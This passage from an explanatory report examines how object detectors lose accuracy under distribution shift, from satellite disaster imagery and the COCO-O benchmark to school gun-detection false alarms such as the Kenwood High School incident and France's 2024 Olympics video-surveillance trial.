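Adapting in small steps from March, when the teacher is still nearly as accurate as in winter, is therefore safer than starting in July. A filter for boxes that never move, like the one for false alarms in camera-trap images, would remove the bollard, but it would also remove a person asleep on a bench. A small labelled sample each month would show whether the adapted detector is better than the old one, and the operator could go back to the old weights if it isn't. The operator could also use those labels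 for training. At Aalborg, retraining with 100 extra labelled frames raised YOLOv5's score by 17.8 points in April, so an operator who can get frames labelled may have little need for the teacher.

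## Satellite and aerial detectors in new regions and viewing angles

Relief agencies that use detectors to find damaged buildings in satellite images need results soon after a flood or hurricane, so they have little time to label new images and retrain. Their labelled images come from earlier disasters, often in other countries.

Domain generalisation tries to train a detector for places from which the developers have no images, not even the unlabelled ones that domain adaptation uses. It depends on finding features that stay the same from place to place. If all the houses in the training images have red roofs, a detector can find houses by their colour, but it will then fail in a town with grey roofs. If the training images include both kinds of town, relying on red increases the training loss, so the detector has to learn features that the houses share. Researchers usually test this by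 training on all regions but one and testing on the one left out, as ecologists do with camera-trap sites.

### Climate zones, floods and hurricanes

In *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) built three datasets for such tests, together called RWDS:

- RWDS-CZ covers a tropical, a dry and a temperate climate zone, which differ in vegetation, terrain and building style. The images come from xView, a worldwide collection in which one pixel covers 0.3 m of ground. The researchers kept 16 object classes with at least 30 examples in every zone.
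- RWDS-FR shows buildings after floods in India and the United States, labelled "damaged" or "no damage". The type of disaster is the same, but the buildings and settlements are different.
- RWDS-HE uses the same two labels for four hurricanes in North America. According to QCRI's *Introducing RWDS*, a summary from the institute where two of the researchers work, the hurricanes differ in damage patterns, intensity and affected infrastructure.

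Al-Emadi and colleagues describe these differences as covariate shift, but the class proportions in their object counts differ too. Damaged buildings make up 21% of the training objects for Hurricane Florence, 35% for Michael, 50% for Harvey and 82% for Matthew. The label "damaged" also seems to cover everything from minor damage to total destruction, so a typical damaged building may look different after each storm.

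They trained six detectors with default settings on tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and the one-stage detector TOOD are older designs. DINO is the successor of DETR. Grounding DINO and GLIP learned from images paired with text and can search for objects described in words.

The table shows mAP on COCO's averaged metric. The first number in each cell is for a detector trained in the test region, and the second is the average for detectors each trained in one other region. Mask R-CNN and TOOD scored close to Faster R-CNN.

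| Test region | Faster R-CNN | DINO | Grounding DINO | GLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical zone | 7.2 / 3.9 | 11.0 / 5.6 | 12.9 / 7.5 | 9.8 / 6.3 |
| Dry zone | 7.5 / 6.0 | 9.6 / 8.0 | 10.8 / 10.0 | 8.8 / 8.2 |
| Temperate zone | 7.7 / 3.4 | 11.0 / 5.6 | 13.1 / 7.1 | 9.2 / 5.4 |
| Floods, India | 4.5 / 1.3 | 7.0 / 2.2 | 6.7 / 3.3 | 6.7 / 3.3 |
| Floods, US | 25.5 / 1.8 | 30.8 / 4.3 | 31.3 / 10.8 | 30.7 / 11.9 |
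| Hurricane Florence | 34.5 / 8.6 | 36.5 / 12.0 | 39.3 / 17.4 | 40.8 / 19.0 |
| Hurricane Michael | 18.6 / 6.5 | 20.6 / 7.6 | 24.2 / 9.3 | 23.9 / 10.2 |
| Hurricane Harvey | 25.1 / 3.7 | 31.4 / 4.9 | 31.0 / 7.7 | 29.2 / 7.0 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 1.5 / 0.3 | 2.5 / 0.8 | 3.3 / 1.2 | 3.7 / 1.3 |

Every detector lost accuracy in every new region. Faster R-CNN had the largest drop, scoring 93% lower on the American floods when trained on data from India instead of the United States.

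Some scores are very low even without a shift. In the climate zones this is partly because the objects are tiny. A car 4.5 m long is only 15 pixels long at xView's resolution, and *SkySeaLand* (2026), another satellite dataset, notes that objects in such images are often smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. For Hurricane Matthew, Al-Emadi and colleagues suspect noisy labels and class imbalance. The percentage losses for Matthew mean little because a detector that scores 3.7 without a shift can drop by only a few points.

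### Which detectors lost least

GLIP lost the smallest share of its score, or tied for the smallest, in eight of the nine test regions. But a small percentage loss can also come from a low starting score. In all three climate zones, Grounding DINO lost at least as large a share as GLIP and still scored higher outside its training zone, so it would be the better choice there.

Al-Emadi and colleagues suggest that Grounding DINO performs better in new regions because its designers built it to handle unfamiliar classes. The feature network may be another reason, since the three older designs use a different type from the other detectors. It can't explain every difference, though, because DINO and GLIP both use the network Swin-L and still performed differently in a new region. On the American floods, DINO and GLIP scored 30.8 and 30.7 when trained there, but 4.3 and 11.9 when trained in India.

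This comparison suggests that training with text is the explanation, though the two detectors also differ in other ways. *Robust Onion* (2026), however, finds that the robustness of these detectors depends mainly on the feature network, while the pretraining strategy and captions contribute little. But that study tested images degraded by blur, pixelation and similar noise, and a detector that withstands blur could still fail on unfamiliar roofs.

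The sizes of the losses are less certain than the ranking. The dry zone, where all detectors lost least, has only 43,272 training objects, compared with 117,265 in the tropical zone and 124,717 in the temperate zone. Detectors from the other two zones therefore had nearly three times as much training data as the local detector, which probably made the shift look less harmful than it was. In the tropical and temperate zones, the imbalance makes the shift look more harmful.

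The split within each region may also inflate the scores of detectors tested in the region they were trained on. The procedure assigns whole images to training, validation and test sets based on their object counts, without considering where they were taken. A test image may therefore show streets close to those in a training image.

Error types reveal little about why accuracy falls in a new region. Detectors trained in the tropical zone mainly misclassified objects when tested in the dry zone. Al-Emadi and colleagues found a similar pattern in detectors trained and tested in the dry zone, so misclassification is not specific to the shift. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a related limitation of older benchmarks such as DOTAv2, whose images are concentrated in certain places and periods. These benchmarks can show that accuracy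 falls in a new region, but not which difference is responsible.

### Training on one region or several

Al-Emadi and colleagues also trained each detector on all the regions except the test region. The floods cover only two countries, so this was possible only for the climate zones and hurricanes. These are the results for Grounding DINO:

| Test region | Trained there | Trained on one other region (average) | Trained on all other regions |
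|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical zone | 12.9 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Dry zone | 10.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Temperate zone | 13.1 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Hurricane Florence | 39.3 | 17.4 | 28.2 |
| Hurricane Michael | 24.2 | 9.3 | 12.8 |
| Hurricane Harvey | 31.0 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Training on several regions raised the score outside those regions for all six detectors in all three climate zones. It also raised the score in 21 of the 24 hurricane comparisons, and the three exceptions were all on Matthew. The gain varied a lot. Grounding DINO recovered about half of its lost score on Florence but less than a tenth on Harvey.

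More regions also mean more training objects, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from variety. Results on the dry zone suggest that quantity matters. Grounding DINO scored slightly higher there after training on the other two zones, which had 5.6 times as many objects, than after training on the dry zone itself. The middle column is also an average, which a poor source region pulls down, so a developer who trains on all the regions instead of the best single one might gain less than the table suggests. Training on the same total number of objects, once from one region and once from several, would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

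Training on several hurricanes doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on the hurricanes included in training. Al-Emadi and colleagues report a slight reduction, but their tables don't support this, since 12 of the 24 scores rose, 11 fell and one stayed the same.

The choice of detector mattered about as much as the number of training regions. On Hurricane Florence, Faster R-CNN scored 12.7 after training on the three other hurricanes. GLIP averaged 19.0 after training on one of them and reached 30.7 after training on all three.

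RWDS shows what standard detectors gain from more source regions, but it does not test whether algorithms designed for domain generalisation would add to that gain. *CoDEx* (2025) compares such algorithms on satellite images, but for classifying images, outlining land types and finding changes, not for detecting objects.

### Better scores and smaller losses

Developers often choose a detector by its COCO score, so it matters whether the performance of higher-scoring detectors also drops less under a shift. *COCO-O* (2023) tested this with more than 100 detectors. Mao, Chen and colleagues searched the web for combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car" and labelled 6,782 images with COCO's 80 classes. The images show six kinds of shift: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects such as toys, cartoons, tattoos and sketches.

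Faster R-CNN fell from 37.4 on COCO to 16.4 on COCO-O, which the paper reports as a 55.7% loss. It scored 25.1 in bad weather but only 9.8 on sketches, which have no colour or texture.

Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 classic detectors and found that each extra point on COCO came with about 0.45 points on COCO-O. They then defined effective robustness as the distance from this line:

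ER = mAP(COCO-O) − 0.45 · mAP(COCO)

A detector with an ER of 0 loses 55% of its score on COCO-O, whether its COCO score is 30 or 60. Among these detectors, a better COCO score therefore predicted a better COCO-O score but not a smaller relative loss.

Some detectors were far from the line. DETR scored higher than YOLOX-S on COCO (42.0 against 40.5) but lower on COCO-O (17.1 against 20.6). Replacing Faster R-CNN's feature network with a stronger one, PVTv2-B2, raised its COCO-O score by 8.5 points, while newer versions of the later parts changed the score by at most about two points. Training for longer did not make the detectors more robust.

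Some training methods helped. Repainting training images in other styles raised Faster R-CNN's score on COCO-O from 16.4 to 20.4 and lowered its COCO score by 0.7 points. Two of the six COCO-O test categories are paintings and cartoons, so this augmentation partly imitates the test. RobustDet, a method meant to protect detectors against deliberate attacks, lowered the scores on both sets.

The same pattern appears in RWDS with the score in the training region in place of the COCO score. On Hurricane Florence, the six detectors rank in the same order whether they were trained on Florence or on other hurricanes. But for the American floods, a developer could not have learned from the training-region score that GLIP was a better choice than DINO.

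### Detectors trained on far more data

The largest improvements came from extra training data. The last four detectors in the table learned from much more data than the first four, which used only standard data. The last two rows come from *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a general image model that is not a version of the detector DINO.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 |
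| YOLOX-S | 40.5 | 20.6 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 17.1 |
| ViTDet-H | 58.7 | 34.3 |
| GLIP-L | 51.4 | 48.0 |
| EVA | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| PEspatial with DETA | 65.3 | 64.0 |
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | 65.6 | 66.4 |

GLIP-L ranked 25th among 53 strong detectors on COCO but third on the shifted images of COCO-O. By 2025 the gap between performance on ordinary and shifted images had closed, and the detector built on DINOv3 did slightly better on the shifted ones. Its developers kept the image model fixed and trained only the detection part, which has about 100 million of the roughly 7 billion parameters.

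These results may not show that the detectors can handle unfamiliar images. Mao and colleagues warned in 2023 that large models may have seen similar images during training. A model trained on many cartoons does not face a distribution shift when tested on cartoons. This hardly matters to a user if the detector works, but the result is then weak evidence of how well it handles images that are rare on the web.

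Satellite images are also harder for these models because the objects are small. *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (2025) built fast detectors on DINOv3 and found that they improved on their predecessors mainly for medium and large objects, while accuracy on small objects hardly changed.

A more direct approach is to collect more satellite images. *LEVIRDet* (2026) introduces a dataset with 159 classes and a detector trained on it, then tests the detector on other benchmarks without further training. At an IoU of 0.50, the detector scored an AP of 98.8 on CarPK, a dataset of cars in car parks, but 60.4 on the ships in another dataset. The training data included images from the training sets of some of these benchmarks, but on the six without this overlap, the detector still led its strongest competitor by 4.7 points on average. Testing it on RWDS would show whether it can also detect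 damage from a storm for which there are no labelled images yet.

### A different angle

An object's appearance also changes with the angle of the camera. Imagine a truck 10 m long, 3 m wide and 3 m high, photographed from far away at an angle θ from the vertical, with the camera facing its long side. The visible area is

10 · (3 · cos θ + 3 · sin θ),

where the first term is the roof and the second is the side. At 10 degrees from the vertical, the side makes up 15% of the visible area. At 60 degrees it makes up 63%. A detector trained on steep views has therefore hardly seen most of what an oblique view shows.

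*Training Domain-invariant Object Detector Faster with Feature Replay and Slow Learner* (2021) summarises earlier evidence of this problem. Most satellite datasets at the time contained only images taken from straight above, and models trained on them did worse on oblique images. Researchers had also measured how performance dropped with changes in viewing angle in drone footage. A model could also do worse on images of another region, even from the same satellite, because the colours were different.

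An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program also performed poorly on data from a different sensor and viewing angle. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021) reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence and surveillance officer. Simpson said the program first received data from a sensor with an oblique view, used to search for a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost directly above, and was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

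The 90% figure was the program's own confidence, not its accuracy before the test. Simpson said, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The article reports only that the program had performed well under perfect conditions, without giving an accuracy figure, so the size of the fall to 25% is unknown.

The cause is also uncertain because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, though Defense One calls the change "a subtle tweak". Simpson blamed the training data, which is plausible, but isolating the effect of the angle would have required testing the program on images taken by the first sensor from a steep angle.

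The article also omits the program's name and the number of images in the test. With 20 images, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 25% would be about ±19 percentage points, and with 200 it would be about ±6.

It also does not define accuracy, which affects what the two percentages mean together. If the images contained 100 missiles and the program returned 28 boxes, 25 of them correct, it would have found 25% of the missiles, and 90% confidence in its boxes would have been about right. Simpson's description of the program as "confidently wrong" suggests instead that most of its detections were false, in which case raising the confidence threshold would have removed few of the false ones.

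Collecting more images is harder for an air force than for a carmaker. Defense One notes that the military may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are hard to get from any angle. Researchers therefore increasingly generate synthetic training images. The article does not say whether the Air Force did this in this case, or whether anyone retrained and retested the program.

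## Gun detectors on school security cameras

Few security cameras ever record a gun attack, and the footage is often low-resolution. Researchers have therefore trained gun detectors on film stills, catalogue pictures and staged attacks, which look different from the view of a camera above a school entrance. Guns also appear far more often in these images than in footage from any school.

### Guns in datasets and guns on camera

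In *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance*, Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2020) note that most public handgun datasets show the weapon in profile, filling the picture, against a plain background. A security camera usually records people from a distance, at low resolution and sometimes in bad light. The person's hand may also hide all of the gun except the barrel.

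Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023) built the *CCTV-Gun* benchmark from images with a security camera's point of view. They drew on three existing sources and discarded images that did not fit, including 4,954 stock photographs that made up nearly two thirds of the Monash collection.

| Source | Content | Frame size | Average handgun size (pixels) | Images with a handgun | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
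| Monash | Staged attacks | 512 × 512 | 25 | 2,852 of 2,857 | 41 |
| USRT | Staged attack | 1,920 × 1,080 | 47 | 1,115 of 3,294 | 3 |
| UCF | Real robberies and shootings | 320 × 240 | 16 | 1,597 of 1,616 | 76 |

The guns in UCF, the real crime footage, have the fewest pixels, but they are not small relative to the frame. The side of a gun's bounding box is 5% of the frame's width in UCF, about the same as in Monash and twice as much as in USRT. Enlarging the UCF frames would therefore bring their guns to an ordinary size, but with very little detail.

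### Testing on footage from another source

Yellapragada and colleagues trained five detectors on each source and tested them on held-out images from the same source. They then trained each detector on two sources and tested it on the third. All the detectors started from COCO weights. The table shows AP for handguns at an IoU of 0.50. The first number in each cell is for training on the same source, and the second is for training on the other two.

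| Detector | Monash | USRT | UCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 86.8 / 47.8 | 43.7 / 22.1 | 43.4 / 3.7 |
| Deformable DETR, ResNet-50 | 89.3 / 61.2 | 36.5 / 15.9 | 48.4 / 11.7 |
| DetectoRS, ResNet-50 | 87.4 / 60.7 | 48.9 / 25.7 | 54.5 / 10.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 91.7 / 48.5 | 44.8 / 26.2 | 57.4 / 6.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ConvNeXt-T | 88.2 / 47.9 | 48.1 / 27.3 | 56.7 / 7.7 |

Detectors trained only on staged attacks were nearly useless on real ones. The best score was 11.7, and Swin-T, which did best on UCF when trained on it, came fourth of five without that training. Scores with and without training on a source are not strictly comparable, because the former cover only the source's test images and the latter cover all its images. But the differences on UCF, 37 to 51 points, are too large for this to explain.

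Much of the loss on UCF probably comes from its coarse footage rather than from the guns. The detectors also had to find people, who vary little from one source to another, yet the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN fell from an AP of 87.2 for people to 16.0 on UCF. On each of the other two sources, detectors that had not been trained on it still scored above 83 for people.

Extra training on staged attacks did not help with the real footage either. Yellapragada and colleagues trained five detectors on COCO, then on the staged attacks, then on UCF. Four did worse than when they skipped the staged attacks, and the fifth did equally well. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 scored 32.2 with the staged attacks and 43.4 without them. Shrinking the staged images first, as Yu and colleagues did for people at sea, might have made them more useful.

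AP was also lower on images containing everyday objects that resemble handguns, such as mobile phones. It was between 68 and 74 on 29 such images from the Monash test set, compared with 87 to 92 on the whole set. Nearly every image in the Monash and UCF sources contains a gun, so these scores are a poor guide to how often a detector would raise a false alarm in an ordinary corridor.

### Using the body as a clue

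When a gun covers only a few pixels, the person's posture may be easier to recognise than the weapon. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues therefore built a detector that estimates the positions of 25 points on each body and uses the elbow and wrist to draw a box around each hand. A classifier then uses the image inside the box and a stick-figure image of the same side of the body to predict whether the hand holds a gun. In their tests, the method's AP was between 4.2 and 18.9 points higher than that of the best earlier approach.

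The gain depends on armed people having different postures from unarmed people. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues took their training images from clips of a man posing with a handgun in a room, videos of shooting practice, and a video game. People in a school hold phones, drinks and snacks, sometimes with a bent arm at hip height, and a classifier trained on few such examples may report a gun based on posture alone.

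Newer studies are still short of realistic footage. Rastogi (2025), in a paper also called *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, combines film images, the Monash set and web pictures with images from generative AI. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) reports that labelled gun video is severely scarce. Its method first classifies whole clips as "gun" or "no gun" and runs a detector only on the "gun" clips. This saves computing time, but the detector never runs on clips that the classifier wrongly labels "no gun".

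*Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) finds that Indian public places are also poorly represented in public datasets. To add blunt weapons, the researchers filmed 15 scenes with a smartphone and combined 336 frames from the videos with an existing dataset of guns and knives. If the blunt weapons appear only in the new scenes, a detector could identify them partly by the background, as the camera-trap classifiers did with rocks.

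### How rare guns change the meaning of an alarm

A detector can score well on a test set and still produce almost nothing but false alarms once deployed. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a weapon detector with 94.3% precision and 90.2% recall on 2,191 held-out images, only 444 of which had no weapon in them. In a school, practically every frame has no weapon in it. This difference in how often weapons appear is an extreme case of label shift.

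Bayes' rule gives the effect on precision. Let π be the share of frames that show a gun, r the probability of an alarm on such a frame, and f the probability of an alarm on a frame without a gun. The detector raises alarms on a share r · π of all frames because of guns and on a share f · (1 − π) by mistake, so the probability that an alarm is true is

P(gun | alarm) = r · π / [r · π + f · (1 − π)].

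A hypothetical detector flags 90% of images that show a gun (r = 0.9) and 1% of images that don't (f = 0.01). On a test set in which 80% of images show a gun, 0.72/(0.72 + 0.002) = 99.7% of its alarms are true. If one frame in a billion from a school's cameras shows a gun, about one alarm in 11 million is true. The detector tells the two kinds of image apart equally well in both settings, so the difference comes entirely from how often guns appear.

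Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland give an idea of the scale. They have 9,500 cameras, according to a state investigation that The Baltimore Banner reported. Suppose the software examines one frame a second from each for ten hours a day:

9,500 × 36,000 = 342 million frames a day.

Even at one false alarm per 100 million frames, staff would receive about three a day, or 616 in a 180-day school year. If one frame in a billion showed a gun, there would be about 62 such frames a year, which might come from three incidents of 20 seconds each. With three real incidents and 616 false alarms, about one alarm in 200 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to one per 20 billion frames.

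Research test sets are far too small to check rates like these. If a detector raised no false alarms on 444 images without weapons, the usual 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate would be 3/444, or 0.7%. At that rate, the county's cameras could still raise 2.3 million false alarms a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million independent frames with no false alarms. The county's cameras would record more than that in a day at the assumed frame rate, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the test would take longer.

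Deployed systems use extra checks to reduce false alarms. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework* applies a stricter confidence filter and requires a detection to persist over several frames. These checks remove brief false detections, but an object that looks like a gun for several seconds will still pass.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County uses Gun Detect, a system from the Virginia company Omnilert. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the software searches footage from existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms. Omnilert's staff review detections above a set threshold and pass the plausible ones to the school district, whose safety staff decide whether to involve the police. The district introduced the system in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024.

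On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

- 7:04 pm: Omnilert issued an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 pm: two district safety officials and a police representative reviewed it and cancelled it.
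- 7:17 pm: the school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23 pm: the first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

According to the students' lawsuit, which Simpson (2026) describes in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, at least six police cars came. Officers, several with guns drawn, ordered four Black teenagers to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon.

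IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that the complaint also puts the alert's confidence at 90%. The chance that the object was a gun could be much lower, because it depends on how common guns are among the objects the cameras record. Suppose that developers had calibrated the score on a collection in which half of the objects were guns. Guns would then receive a score of 90% nine times as often as other objects. If only one in 10,000 of the objects that people hold in front of school cameras is a gun, an object with that score has about a 0.09% chance of being one. Omnilert's method for calculating its score is not public.

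### The bag or the hand

Omnilert and the state investigators explain the false alarm differently. In *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, a company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it had made it look like a gun. He said it still looked like a gun to most people who knew it was a bag of chips. Allen, who had been shown the picture by police, said it looked like a bag of chips.

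Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". According to The Banner's account of the report, the position and angle of Allen's hand caused the alert. He was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers at a slight angle.

The two explanations overlap, since the company also mentioned how Allen held the bag, but they would require different corrections. If colour and light caused the alarm, the training set may need more pictures taken in the evening under artificial light. If the position of his hand caused it, the set may need more pictures of people holding harmless things at hip height. Engineers with access to the detector could test both explanations by changing the bag's colour in one copy of the frame and the angle of the hand in another, then comparing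 the scores. None of the published accounts mentions such a test.

The Inspector General also found no racial bias because the software does not consider race or gender. It could still raise more false alarms for students with some skin tones, for instance if a dark object is harder to make out in a dark hand. Allen's grandfather raised a similar concern. Comparing false alarm rates for different groups of students would show whether the errors fall equally on them.

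### From a cancelled alert to drawn guns

The detector had raised a false alarm by 7:04 pm, and Omnilert's reviewer repeated the mistake by forwarding the picture. The district's reviewers then cancelled the alert within about two minutes. If everyone had acted on the cancellation, the false alarm would have taken only a moment of a few people's time. The police came because the cancellation did not reach, or did not stop, the people who called them.

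Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message with the cancellation. The principal told them that she noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, however, the lawsuit alleges that she overrode the cancellation, and that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

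The Inspector General's recommendations, as the Banner reports them, concern this second failure. They include reconsidering how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training executive staff and police twice a year. The office could not confirm that administrators had received the original training in person, because the district supplied no attendance logs. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained its administrators.

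The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are the company, the county, the school board and individual officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing the students. The students seek damages and a court order that would bar the county from using Gun Detect or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. Omnilert says it is sorry for what the students went through and will respond in court. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

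Better training data might have prevented the Kenwood alert, but school staff would still have had to handle other alerts. They have received thousands since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The students who sued count the rest as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The detector's error rate may be lower than that figure implies, because some alerts may have been correct detections that needed no police, such as a toy gun or an officer's pistol.

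The students' lawyer claims that the county has 12 false positives a day. At the assumed 342 million frames a day, that would be one per 28.5 million frames. If he is counting only alerts that reached the district, the detector itself produces more false positives than that, because Omnilert's reviewers have already removed some.

### A clarinet, and a pistol out of view

Another system, ZeroEyes, mistook a clarinet for a gun at a Florida middle school, which went into lockdown. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* places this a few months after the events at Kenwood. ZeroEyes also has people check each image before an alert goes out, so if they followed the usual procedure in Florida, a reviewer also accepted the clarinet as a gun. Reviewers who see a small, blurred shape that the software has already marked as a gun may make some of the same errors.

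Omnilert's gun detection system was running but raised no alarm during a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025. A 17-year-old fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. In Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, Omnilert confirms that the pistol was never in view of the cameras that ran gun detection.

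By this account, the system missed the gun because of gaps in camera coverage, and no change to the training data would have helped. The system's chance of detecting a gun is the chance that the gun appears on a monitored camera multiplied by the detector's recall. If half of all guns stay out of view and the detector finds 90% of the others, the system finds 45% of all guns. Omnilert has since recommended that schools enable detection on all eligible cameras where feasible.

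A statement by the school district suggests a different cause. An injured student sued Omnilert on 1 May 2026. His complaint, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, cites a district spokesman who said the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". If the pistol was visible but too far away, the detector missed an object that looked small in the image. That could happen with or without a distribution shift, depending on how many distant guns the training set contained.

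### The case for using the systems

The companies argue that a school can act sooner if it learns of a visible gun before anyone fires it. Their software works with schools' existing cameras, and Omnilert and ZeroEyes say that it does not use facial recognition. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Omnilert describes its system, which runs in more than 600 schools, as one layer of a school's safety plan.

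Defenders of these systems say false alarms have to be accepted to avoid missing a gun. After the false alarm at Kenwood, the county's superintendent said that the program had done what it was supposed to do by alerting people. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes her as saying that "humans have to verify" what the system finds.

This argument has some force. If missing a gun is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary check, the system should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a gun exceeds about 0.01%, and nearly all alarms will then be false. But the ratio depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A check that takes a safety official a minute does little harm, while armed officers pointing guns at teenagers could end in a death. If one false alarm in a thousand leads to an armed response, the calculation should include that risk.

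The magazine Undark found little or no empirical evidence that camera-based gun detectors have prevented shootings in schools or other real settings. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world.

### Did distribution shift cause these errors?

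In published research, detectors trained on staged attacks did badly on real footage, so distribution shift is a plausible cause of the alarms over the chips and the clarinet. But those detectors were open research models, and there appear to be no public data on which images Omnilert or ZeroEyes trained on, or on how often their detectors err on school cameras. Without such data, it is impossible to tell whether distribution shift caused the alarms. A detector trained on plenty of school footage could make the same mistakes if the objects were too blurred to identify.

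Baltimore County already has much of the data an investigation would need in its thousands of alerts, which come with images, camera locations and the decisions of the staff who reviewed them. If false alarms are concentrated at a few cameras, at dusk or around certain objects, comparing those conditions with the training images would show whether the training set lacked them. The alerts don't include guns that the detector missed. The district could measure how often it misses them by having someone carry replica weapons past the cameras in an empty school, at the distances and in the light typical of when students are there.

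## The French trial of automated video surveillance around the 2024 Olympics

There are no public error figures for the American school systems, but France has published some for similar software. Article 10 of a law of 19 May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics and Paralympics, allowed software to search security video in real time for a fixed list of events and alert an operator. The results are in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées*, delivered in January 2025 by an official evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation) chaired by Christian Vigouroux. The police and transport operators that used the software sat on the committee and approved the chapter on technical performance together with the independent members.

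### Eight events and four operators

A decree listed eight situations to detect: abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, entry into a closed area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movement, excessive crowd density and fire. Operators could search for them only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The law banned facial recognition and left every decision to a person.

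Four operators took part: the Paris police prefecture, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the town of Cannes. By the end of 2024 they had used the software at about 30 events and 70 places, with about 800 cameras. Cannes used software from Videtics, and the other three used software from Wintics. Only Cannes searched for firearms, because Wintics considered its software not good enough at finding them.

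The software did not learn from the video it analysed. Before each event, the supplier and the operator calibrated every camera by drawing the zone to watch and setting thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre.

### How many alerts were correct

The operators judged their own alerts. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they gave the committee.

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | Correct |
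|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a closed area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 79% |
| Entry into a closed area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 74% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 88% |
| Crowd density | Police, Paralympics | 401 | 90% |
| Crowd density | SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 100% |
| Wrong direction | Police, Paralympics | 21 | 100% |
| Crowd movement | Police, Paralympics | 2 | 100% |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 22% |
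| Abandoned objects | SNCF, six events | 629 | 33% |
| Fire | Police, Paralympics | 7 | 57% |

The police dropped the detection of fallen people after calibration because the software confused them with objects of a similar size. There are no comparable counts for weapons.

SNCF's totals are slightly inconsistent. It says more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, but 168 of its alerts for abandoned objects in that period were false. If the six events in the table include the Olympics, at least 54 of its 714 intrusion alerts were false too, so at most 78% of the 989 alerts can have been correct.

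The share of correct alerts also depends on how often an event occurs, as with guns in schools, so the table is a poor way to compare how well the software handled each task. The number of alerts per camera is a better measure of the burden on staff. SNCF searched for abandoned objects on 161 cameras during the Olympics and had about one false alert per camera for the whole Games. One of its video operators told the committee that the false alerts did not bother him.

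At the Cannes film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about one every 30 seconds for the single officer on duty. Officers processed 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. The town raised the alert thresholds for later events, and its officers reported far fewer false alerts.

### Missed events

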